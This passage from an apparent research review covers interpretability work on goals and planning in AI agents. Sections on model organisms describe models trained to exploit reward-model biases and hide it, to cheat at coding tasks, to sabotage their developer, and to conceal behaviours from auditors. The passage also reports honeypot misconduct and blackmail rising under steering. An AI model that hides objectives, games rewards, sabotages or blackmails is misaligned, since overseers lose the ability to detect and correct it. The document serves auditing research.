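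A vector for the top-right corner had the reverse pattern. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, and subtracting it had no effect. The study identified channels for the cheese but not for the corner. The corner is in the same direction in every maze, so the network may not need to compute its location each time, and the pull towards it may come from the weights.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several studies have examined the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a type of network that plays the game well. It keeps an internal state from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs its three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. Its training provided rewards but no simulator of the game, so any planning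 had to develop inside the network.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. "Never" was a possible answer for both. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what is needed to predict its own moves.

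The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, an obvious short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves at the start, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows predicted the agent's later actions increasingly well.

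During training, extra waiting time began to help the agent solve more levels only once the probes could decode its plans reasonably well. This timing supports the idea that the agent uses these routes.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the routes affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route and its correct-direction vector to the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these vectors with random vectors of similar length.

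| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their success varied widely from one set to the next. One reason may be that the space is small, with only 32 numbers per square. A random vector in it has a typical cosine similarity of about 0.18 with any given direction, so this control is stricter than it would be in a language model. The probe vectors still beat the random ones at every layer.

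These edits changed the agent's route, but it still put every box on a target. After an edit at the first square of the long route, the agent worked out the rest itself.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on hard standard levels instead of specially designed ones. They raised the activation's projection on a probe's direction to a chosen minimum, much as in activation capping. They scored the probes from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines recall (the share of true cases that a probe finds) with precision (the share of its positive answers that are right).

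| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that changed the move as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case for box directions, an edit counts as successful if the box moved in any of the three alternative directions without getting obviously stuck. This is fair because the agent tended to resist pushes that would have trapped a box.

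The probe for box directions predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. The probe for the next target gave almost no control over the network's behaviour, even though it sounds most like a probe for a goal. The network may not store its next target separately, since where the direction arrows end already determines which target a box will reach.

Two other findings suggest that the targets govern the agent's choices. When the experimenters stopped steering it towards a worse plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it. The agent sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. Its plans were worse than usual when it began such a circle and improved faster during it. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. So the circles mostly seem to give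 the network time to finish its plan before it makes a push it can't undo.

### How the agent chooses between routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They labelled its 96 channels by inspection rather than with probes, and found 59 *path channels*, most of which represent movement in a single direction. A high value at a square in a "down" channel for boxes means that the agent will push a box down from that square.

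Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous move reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

Directly editing the agent's path channels changed its moves in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits using the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. For boxes, the rate rose only from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, so the criticism applies mainly to the agent's own movements.

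Because the channels are readable, the weights between them show how the network builds a plan:

1. Activity starts in squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. The weights extend each path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it.
4. When two paths for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

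Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by forcing the negative values to be positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. They also found the extension and suppression mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

They also argue that a path's strength works somewhat like an estimate of its value, and that the network is a genuine *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Researchers had discussed such systems since 2019 without agreeing on a real example.

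One of their experiments complicates the claim about value. They built a level with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, and set the network's starting activations so that the path along each route stopped two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer route. When the longer path stopped three squares short and the shorter one two, the agent took the shorter route. The network seems to choose whichever path connects first and most strongly, so it normally picks short routes because they connect sooner, not because it represents the penalty for each extra step. This is only one level with an artificial starting state, but the result agrees with the mechanism in the weights.

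The network therefore uses the strength of a path to choose between ways of reaching a target, but that strength doesn't show how much the network values the target compared with anything else. The 2024 study looked for a representation of how good each plan was and didn't find one. If some part of this network corresponds to valuing the targets, it is probably the weights that start a path at every target. In that case, examining only the activations would reveal the plan but not what makes the network form it.

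"Mesa-optimiser" is a reasonable name for a network that builds, repairs and carries out plans in this way. But in ordinary Sokoban the intended target is always the rewarded one, so we can't tell from good play whether the network's own target is different. Mini and colleagues could test for a difference in the maze experiment because they moved the cheese away from the corner.

### A language model on a grid of text

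*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies similar methods to OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The prompt shows a grid in which letters mark the agent and the goal and other symbols mark walls and open squares. The model's task is to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids range from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15.

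The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They trained probes to predict what was in a square from an activation and the square's coordinates. A small neural network probe reached its highest accuracy, 75.7 per cent, on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1 per cent. The neural network probe labelled the goal square correctly in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal, even in the largest grids. The activations therefore encode an approximate map of the grid.

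The study infers from the gap between the probes that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The design of the linear probe makes this hard to judge. Its score for "goal" at the square (x, y), given an activation h, has the form

score = w · h + ax + by + c

Moving one square to the right changes this score by a, whatever h contains. So the score is highest in the same corner of every grid, even if h encodes the goal's position linearly. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

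The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. In the 15 × 15 grids, for example, about 21 of every 100 moves were mistakes, and about 13 of those were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

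This is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. On average, 86.9 per cent of the model's moves fitted the true grid, slightly more than fitted the decoded one. In the reverse comparison, between 61.1 and 86.6 per cent of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, depending on the grid's size. A wrong move can also fit a wrong map by luck, since an open grid often has two best moves out of four. Comparing the mistakes with maps that contain random errors of the same size would show how much of the 57.9 per cent is coincidence.

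The evidence for plans is weaker than in Sokoban. A decoder predicting the next ten moves all at once got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before GPT-OSS-20B reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would give 25 per cent for one move and 0.1 per cent for five, but these figures are easy to beat because an agent often makes several moves in the same direction. GPT-OSS-20B can also work out a route in its written reasoning, so it has less need than the Sokoban network to hold a long plan in its activations. The accuracy of decoding the map fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards.

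The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by patching. They prepared pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 runs, even at the positions where the probes had decoded the map. Patching all layers at once changed it, whether at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. In 144 control runs where patching should not have changed the best move, the model's move stayed the same.

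Replacing the activations at the grid's tokens in every layer is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid, so the success of this intervention doesn't confirm that the model uses the map the probes decoded.

### A target named in the prompt

The maze and Sokoban networks learned what to head for from rewards, whereas the language model, GPT-OSS-20B, gets its goal from a prompt that specifies the goal square and instructs it to go there. Any model that understands the prompt must represent the goal's position somehow, so decoding that position doesn't show that the model has adopted the goal as its own.

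Changing the instruction while keeping the grid the same could separate the two. The prompt could tell the model to avoid the goal square, or to count the walls. If the probe still found the square equally well, it would be reading a location that the model can use for any purpose. A representation that differed between instructions to approach the square and instructions to avoid it would be a better candidate for a goal, although it might still only represent what the user had asked for.

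The study comes closer to testing what attracts the model by using a useless object. In one set of grids, the agent had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In another set, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected that key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the routes would collect it about half the time.

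A detour towards a useless object is better evidence that the agent is attracted to the object than a decoded position is, because the detour makes the agent's path longer. But the effect was small. In the grids without a door, 97.2 per cent of moves were optimal, and a non-optimal move has roughly an even chance of bringing the agent closer to any given object.

The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler possible explanation is that the model was following an instruction that didn't apply. Even when the grid has no door, the prompt contains a description of how keys and doors work, with emphasis on the rule that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Running the same grids without that passage would show whether the key still attracts the model.

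## Reading a goal that was deliberately trained in

When GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key, the researchers couldn't tell whether it was drawn to keys or had misapplied an instruction, because nobody knew what the model had learned to pursue. A model organism avoids this problem because researchers trained in its objective and know what it is. They can hide the objective from auditors and count how often the auditors find it. They can also run the same auditing method on a model without the objective to count false alarms. The type-hint model was a model organism for evaluation awareness.

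The main example for goals comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

### A model that tries to please its reward model

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores then guide the chat model's training. Reward models make mistakes, so a chat model can raise its score by exploiting those mistakes instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do this on purpose and to hide it:

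1. They continued its pretraining on text that included synthetic documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model act on 47 of these preferences.
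3. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing. One of the invented preferences is a strong dislike of answers that admit to such flaws, so hiding the objective also serves it.

The five preferences left out of the second step are a useful test. If the model acts on one of them after only reading about it, it has learned more than a separate habit for each of the 47 preferences included in that step.

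### The blind audit

Four teams of people who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

The model's output revealed little. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites the rates for two tricks that Marks and colleagues used to get around the model's training. Samples revealed something about reward-model biases 1.2 per cent of the time when the model had to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 11.4 per cent of the time when it had to continue a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely.

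Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also helped. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes inspecting active SAE features as one of several techniques the teams used to identify the objective. But Marks and colleagues had trained the SAE on the model organism's own data, including the documents about the Oxford paper, so auditors who looked up the texts that activated a feature related to reward models could find those documents directly.

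Later work suggests that this mattered a great deal. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model organism's data but failed with one trained on text without the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that the SAE worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating data.

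The audit tested only whether the teams could name the objective, so their success doesn't show whether removing a feature would have stopped the model from adding chocolate to recipes.

### One feature for many odd habits

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model organism from Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly. They used the original documents but replaced the second training step with direct preference optimisation. For each prompt, they paired the answers that exploited the largest number of applicable biases with those that exploited the fewest. This also made the model exploit the held-out biases more often. Training it to imitate high-scoring answers did not have this effect. After the rebuilt model was trained further to hide its objective, the two tricks that had sometimes worked on the original model almost never worked on it.

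Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then examined the model with an ordinary SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They summed each feature's activation at the token where the assistant's turn begins, across all the training prompts, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimals, recommended films or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents, including mentions of the Oxford study. They take this as evidence of a common mechanism behind the different habits.

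The feature is a promising clue, but a blind auditor might have missed it. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual label wouldn't suggest a hidden objective. The habits involving populations and decimals also resemble technical writing, although those involving film recommendations and voting do not. The researchers only read the feature and didn't ablate it, so they don't know whether the habits depend on it.

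### Finding the objective without the training data

Auditors can search for the goal without the incriminating documents by using natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on generic text to explain the original model organism's activations. They gave it to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the study by Marks and colleagues. The agent could talk to the model organism, read the explanations and submit a report.

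In a typical successful run, the agent noticed an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and found explanations that described it as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data found the underlying motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even when they had other interpretability tools.

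That is a clear improvement, but most runs still failed. If runs were independent, ten of them would have a 72 to 80 per cent chance of at least one success. A real auditor would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

The autoencoder's advantage also depended on which data the agent could search. When the agent could search the pretraining text, it often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it concentrated on the later stages and missed the documents more often, and the autoencoder helped. Autoencoders trained on generic text didn't reliably help in any setting. They showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias itself.

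The result is harder to interpret because the verbaliser, the copy that writes the explanations, started from the model organism's weights and so had also learned about the Oxford paper. Given an activation about a chocolate omelette, it might have produced the words "reward-model bias" from its own training rather than from the activation.

The explanations varied by layer, which is some evidence that the verbaliser was not simply repeating what it remembered, since the layer should then matter less. Explanations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Starting the verbaliser from an ordinary Haiku 3.5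 would be a better check.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues only read the activations of this model. They didn't remove the reward-model pattern to see whether the odd habits stopped.

### "Reward", "fake" and "secretly"

The Jacobian lens, which lists words a model is inclined to say, gave a similar result on the same model organism. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied it at the start of replies to three kinds of prompt: neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that trigger one of the odd habits, and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds, most often when the prompt triggered a habit. They never appeared in the top 25 for a baseline model trained without the objective.

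The researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out from the other top words, most of which were ordinary ones for a chatbot, such as "assistant" and "prompt".

The study also examined a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat at programming. They first trained it on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it often cheated. It also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but not when it worked as a coding agent.

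The researchers gave each stage of this model 40 ordinary coding prompts and forced the reply to begin with "I". In one example, a user asked for a function to check credit card numbers. The top words in the three altered stages included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". The baseline's top words included "code" and "request", so the credit card topic can't explain the difference.

| Stage of training | Words related to deception on ordinary coding prompts |
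|---|---|
| Baseline, without documents or reinforcement learning | Essentially none |
| After the documents | Already frequent |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks | More frequent |
| After safety training | Less frequent, but still present |

The lens showed no such signal on prompts unrelated to coding, which matches where the model misbehaved. But the researchers didn't ablate these words in either model organism, so we don't know whether "secretly" helps produce the cheating or only accompanies it.

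The same study did run an ablation on a different trained disposition. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 at random points in its work, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reasoning based on Anthropic's written principles. Although they trained it only on these reflections, its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" became prominent in the lens. Removing the directions for the new words largely reversed the improvement. This shows that training can create a pattern that drives behaviour, and that the lens can sometimes find it.

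### Comparing internal and behavioural methods

Finding out which auditing method is best in general takes more than one model organism, so *AuditBench* provides 56, based on Llama 3.3 70B. They cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

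An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run, it could hold ordinary conversations with the model and had to finish with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
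| Forcing the start of replies, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were purely behavioural and used a second model to write a wide range of prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. The internal tools were sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. The average effect of these internal tools depended on how the tested model had learned its behaviour and how it had learned to hide that behaviour.

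| Source of the behaviour | Training against confessing | Effect of internal tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Imitating evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
| Example conversations | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

Internal tools could still make a large difference in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing particular laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the behavioural tools.

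In other cases, the agent had the evidence but didn't use it. In a model that cheats by hardcoding test answers, SAEs revealed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. *AuditBench* therefore measures both how much information the tools provide and how well one fairly small model uses them. It doesn't test whether removing an internal pattern stops a behaviour, because it uses steering only to make the model reveal something.

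*Pando* (2026) is another benchmark of deliberately trained models, and it varies whether the model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting the model matched or beat every internal method. When they were missing or misleading, some internal methods helped, but most did not. Varying the explanations is sensible because internal access is most valuable when the model's own account is unreliable.

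Behavioural audits also do well when a model makes little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company but didn't train them to conceal it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and didn't wrongly accuse either of two harmless models.

### Are trained-in objectives too easy to find?

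Researchers usually build a model organism by briefly training a model on one narrow subject. An objective that emerged during ordinary training would develop alongside everything else the model learned, so it might leave a much less distinct trace.

There is good evidence for this concern. Szablewski and colleagues describe an experiment from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which measured the average difference between a model's activations before and after narrow training. Steering the model with this difference often revealed what the training had been about. The method worked less well when the training data also included unrelated material.

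Szablewski and colleagues tested the concern by training three harmless quirks into small models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that most versions of a model showed its quirk about equally often. If a detection method found the quirk more easily in one version than another, the reason was therefore unlikely to be that the version showed it more often.

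In the most realistic version, researchers altered part of OLMo 2's original preference training data, which is public, so that the model acquired the quirk along with its other habits. This often made the quirk harder to find than adding it afterwards did. In another version, a fresh model learned the quirk by imitating conversations with a model that already had it. The usual methods, including the Jacobian lens, generally did much worse on models trained this way. Apart from these two patterns, no training method consistently made quirks easier or harder to read across quirks, models and tools.

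A success rate on one model organism is weak evidence of the success rate on another, even when both behave alike. Natural autoencoder explanations of an ordinary model therefore shouldn't be expected to reveal its goals 12 to 15 per cent of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether gains on implanted behaviours carry over to natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good test model should keep the original's general abilities. According to its survey of earlier work, Marks and colleagues reported how often the target behaviour occurred but did not measure general chat ability or how natural the activations were.

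The realistic versions are also limited, because they are tiny models with harmless quirks, and someone still wrote the data to produce those quirks. Some natural objectives might be easier to find than the one Marks and colleagues planted, since nobody would have deliberately trained the model to hide them.

### Knowledge about an objective, or the objective itself?

Training a model on thousands of documents about reward-model biases stores a lot of information about those biases in the model. When "reward" appears in the lens output, or the Oxford study appears in an explanation, the method may be detecting that information rather than a goal.

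This is a serious problem for the autoencoder audit because of how it was scored. A report succeeded if it established, for example by naming the Oxford study, that the model *knew* of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. This is a reasonable test of whether an auditor has found the root cause, but a model that knew about the study and ignored it might have produced some of the same evidence.

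The researchers examined the coding model after it was trained on the documents but before reinforcement learning, which provides a partial check. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already frequent at that stage, so the pattern doesn't require practice at cheating. Reinforcement learning made these words more frequent without adding new documents, and safety training reduced them along with some of the misbehaviour. The signal therefore seems to reflect more than stored facts.

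In *AuditBench*, by contrast, internal tools helped on average only with models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The tools added almost nothing for models that had learned from example conversations, and so had never been trained on a description of their behaviour. We would expect this if the tools mostly detect descriptions. But the best behavioural tools also helped less with the models trained on conversations, so those models may simply be harder to audit.

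Knowing about a goal is also difficult to separate from pursuing it in models of this kind. The documents in *AuditBench* only described a fictional model's behaviour, but training on them made a model behave that way when told it was the one described. In the replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, rewarding some of the biases made the model act more on others that it had only read about. Its knowledge of reward models had come to guide its behaviour, so it is reasonable to say that it has a general objective. But this doesn't show that the SAE feature or the words in the lens are what guide its choices.

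A control model could help settle this. It would be trained on the same documents and then trained to ignore the biases, so that it had the knowledge without the objective. If the lens still showed "reward" and "bias" when the control model was given an arithmetic question, those words would be poor evidence of a goal.

Researchers could also ablate the pattern in the original model organism, then test whether the model stops exploiting both the trained and the held-out biases and whether it can still answer questions about the Oxford study. If the model stopped exploiting the biases but still knew about the study, the pattern would be a good candidate for part of the objective. If it forgot the study but kept adding chocolate to recipes, the pattern would represent only what the model had read.

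## What the interventions have in common and where they differ

The main cases differ in what researchers could read from activations, what happened when they changed those activations, which control they ran, and whether the result held on new inputs.

| Case | What activations show | Effect of changing them | Control | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test direction in six open models, Heidari and colleagues | AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer | More talk of testing in most models steered | Random directions for reading, but not for steering | Separates new prompts, but with reversed sign in one model |
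| Model trained to write type hints under test | Stated context, real user or evaluator | Fewer type hints | Vector taken from before the habit existed | Worked on the later, trained model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 steered away from suspicion | Features predict misconduct slightly better than chance | Misconduct on honeypots rises from 0 to as much as 9% | Random features cause none | Small effect in sabotage tests, none in financial crimes |
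| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 28 word directions removed | "Fake" and "fictional" before any reply | Blackmail rises from 0 to 7% | No removal of unrelated directions | Six versions of one scenario |
| Sycophancy and hallucination vectors | Predict trait changes from fine-tuning | Steering during training reduces both traits | No random vector | Uneven results in three open models |
| Feature 10 in GPT-4o | Separates misaligned models from aligned ones | Causes or suppresses misalignment | Nine other features that also rose, most with less effect | Similar features in four open models |
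| Assistant Axis | Predicts harmful replies moderately well | Capping cuts harmful answers by nearly 60% | Opposite direction, but no random vector in the main comparisons | Steering works in nine languages |
| Injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B | Features respond to the injection | Restoring the gates cuts detection from 39.5 to 10.1% | Features promoting "Yes" have almost no effect | A trained vector helps with 100 unseen concepts |
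| Cheese in a maze | Channels mark its location | One altered activation often redirects the agent | Random channels don't track the cheese | Cheese vector works only for nearby positions |
| Sokoban | Probes find planned routes | Edits redirect the agent in 90 to 99% of levels | Random vectors do so in 28 to 34% | Weaker on standard levels |
| Language model on a text grid | Approximate location of the goal | Patching works only across all layers | Move unchanged in 144 runs where it should be | Location error stays small in large grids |
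| Planted reward-model objective | "Reward" and "bias" among the top words | Not tested | Words absent without the objective | Also appear on neutral questions |

The controls vary more than anything else in the table. Even a random-vector control rules out only the explanation that any change of that size would have the same effect.

### Different vectors can have the same effect

A vector can change behaviour reliably without being the one the model normally uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with an approximation for small pushes:

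change in token scores ≈ α J v

Here J is a table of how much each token's score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then adding any multiple of u to the steering vector v doesn't change its effect. We can't tell from behaviour alone which of these vectors the model uses, so the steering vector is *non-identifiable*.

If only the first number in a two-number activation affects the output, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is −0.28.

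Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed a classifier's scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. They also computed each steering vector using principal component analysis. The two versions had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the resulting texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

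These tests support a weaker claim than the proof does. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed Qwen's next-token scores 85 to 105 per cent as much as steering did, so it affected the output in ways that the classifiers barely detected. The proof also requires a vector u that has no effect on any prompt, whereas J differs between prompts.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) compared seven kinds of training prompt and found that they produced steering vectors that pointed in different directions but were similarly effective.

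Researchers need more than successful steering to show that a model uses a particular direction. They can check whether the direction predicts behaviour without steering. The evaluation direction did not do so on three of Donnelly and colleagues' four prompt sets. Researchers can also trace the mechanism through the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues did this for an agent that plays Sokoban, and editing the channels they found redirected the agent more often than steering with the earlier probe's vector had.

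### Large pushes leave the normal range

A model's later layers learned to process the activations that text produces, and adding a large vector can give them activations quite unlike those. If the vector is as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, the sum is 1.41 times as long as the original and points 45 degrees away from it. If the vector is only a tenth as long, the sum points about 6 degrees away and is almost the same length as the original.

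Experiments on evaluation awareness have used both sizes. Heidari and colleagues used sizes up to the larger, while the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used sizes at or below the smaller. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that steering often needs a vector at least about as long as the activation.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, almost surely no prompt can produce exactly the same activations as steering. The set of possible prompts is countable, while activations lie in a continuous space, so a steered activation almost always differs from every activation a prompt can produce. A search for matching prompts in three open models also found none. The paper therefore warns against treating a behaviour produced by steering as one that a user could produce with a prompt.

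The warning is sensible, but the theorem doesn't show how unnatural a steered activation is. Even a tiny, harmless change would almost surely produce an activation that never occurs naturally. Two different activations can also lead to the same text, so a prompt might still produce the behaviour through a different activation.

Dose-response curves give more practical information. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured two quantities at each steering strength, using a pair of answers to the same question, one with the target property and one with its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities p and q, then

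preference = ln(p ÷ q)

utility = ln((p + q) ÷ (1 − p − q))

If, for example, p is 0.06 and q is 0.02 before steering, preference is 1.1 and utility is −2.4. If steering then lowers p to 0.006 and q to 0.0002, preference rises to 3.4 but utility falls to −5.1. The first answer is now 30 times as likely as the second, up from 3 times, but the model is 13 times less likely to give one of the two answers.

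In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference generally rose in proportion to the strength of the push when the push was small, then levelled off. Utility was highest when the push was near zero and fell as it grew in either direction. The curves had a similar shape when the researchers changed the weights instead, so editing weights, as Abdelnabi and Salem did, doesn't avoid the loss of utility. Xu and colleagues attribute this loss to activations leaving their usual region. Curves based on this assumption fit well, but they don't directly measure how far the activations strayed.

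An effect that grows steadily at low intervention strengths is better evidence than one that appears just before the output breaks down. This weakens the honeypot results for Sonnet 4.5, because the auditors chose the strength that had the largest effect without garbling the text.

Patching in activations from another real prompt reduces the problem, since each copied value at least occurred naturally. Steering can also follow the curve along which natural activations lie. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, this kept the outputs close to the unaltered model's, while steering in a straight line moved them far away.

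### Easy to read, hard to change

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this choice on models that handle text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, their emotion probe was most accurate at layer 27. They steered the model towards joy on 30 neutral prompts and had a classifier estimate the probability that each reply expressed joy.

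| Layers steered | Change with the joy vector | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 18 | +0.15 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | −0.10 |

At the layer with the best probe, the joy vector did no better than a random one. The study reports a roughly 26-fold gap, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. The ratio between single layers is about seven, and the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero. Layer 27 is also the model's last layer, so no later layers can act on the change.

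One reason for the gap is that the residual stream keeps information after the model has computed it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a probe may therefore succeed many layers after the model formed a concept. Another reason, given in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), is that each activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so a probe can find some way to separate two groups at every layer. Steering at the layer with the best probe had almost no effect there either.

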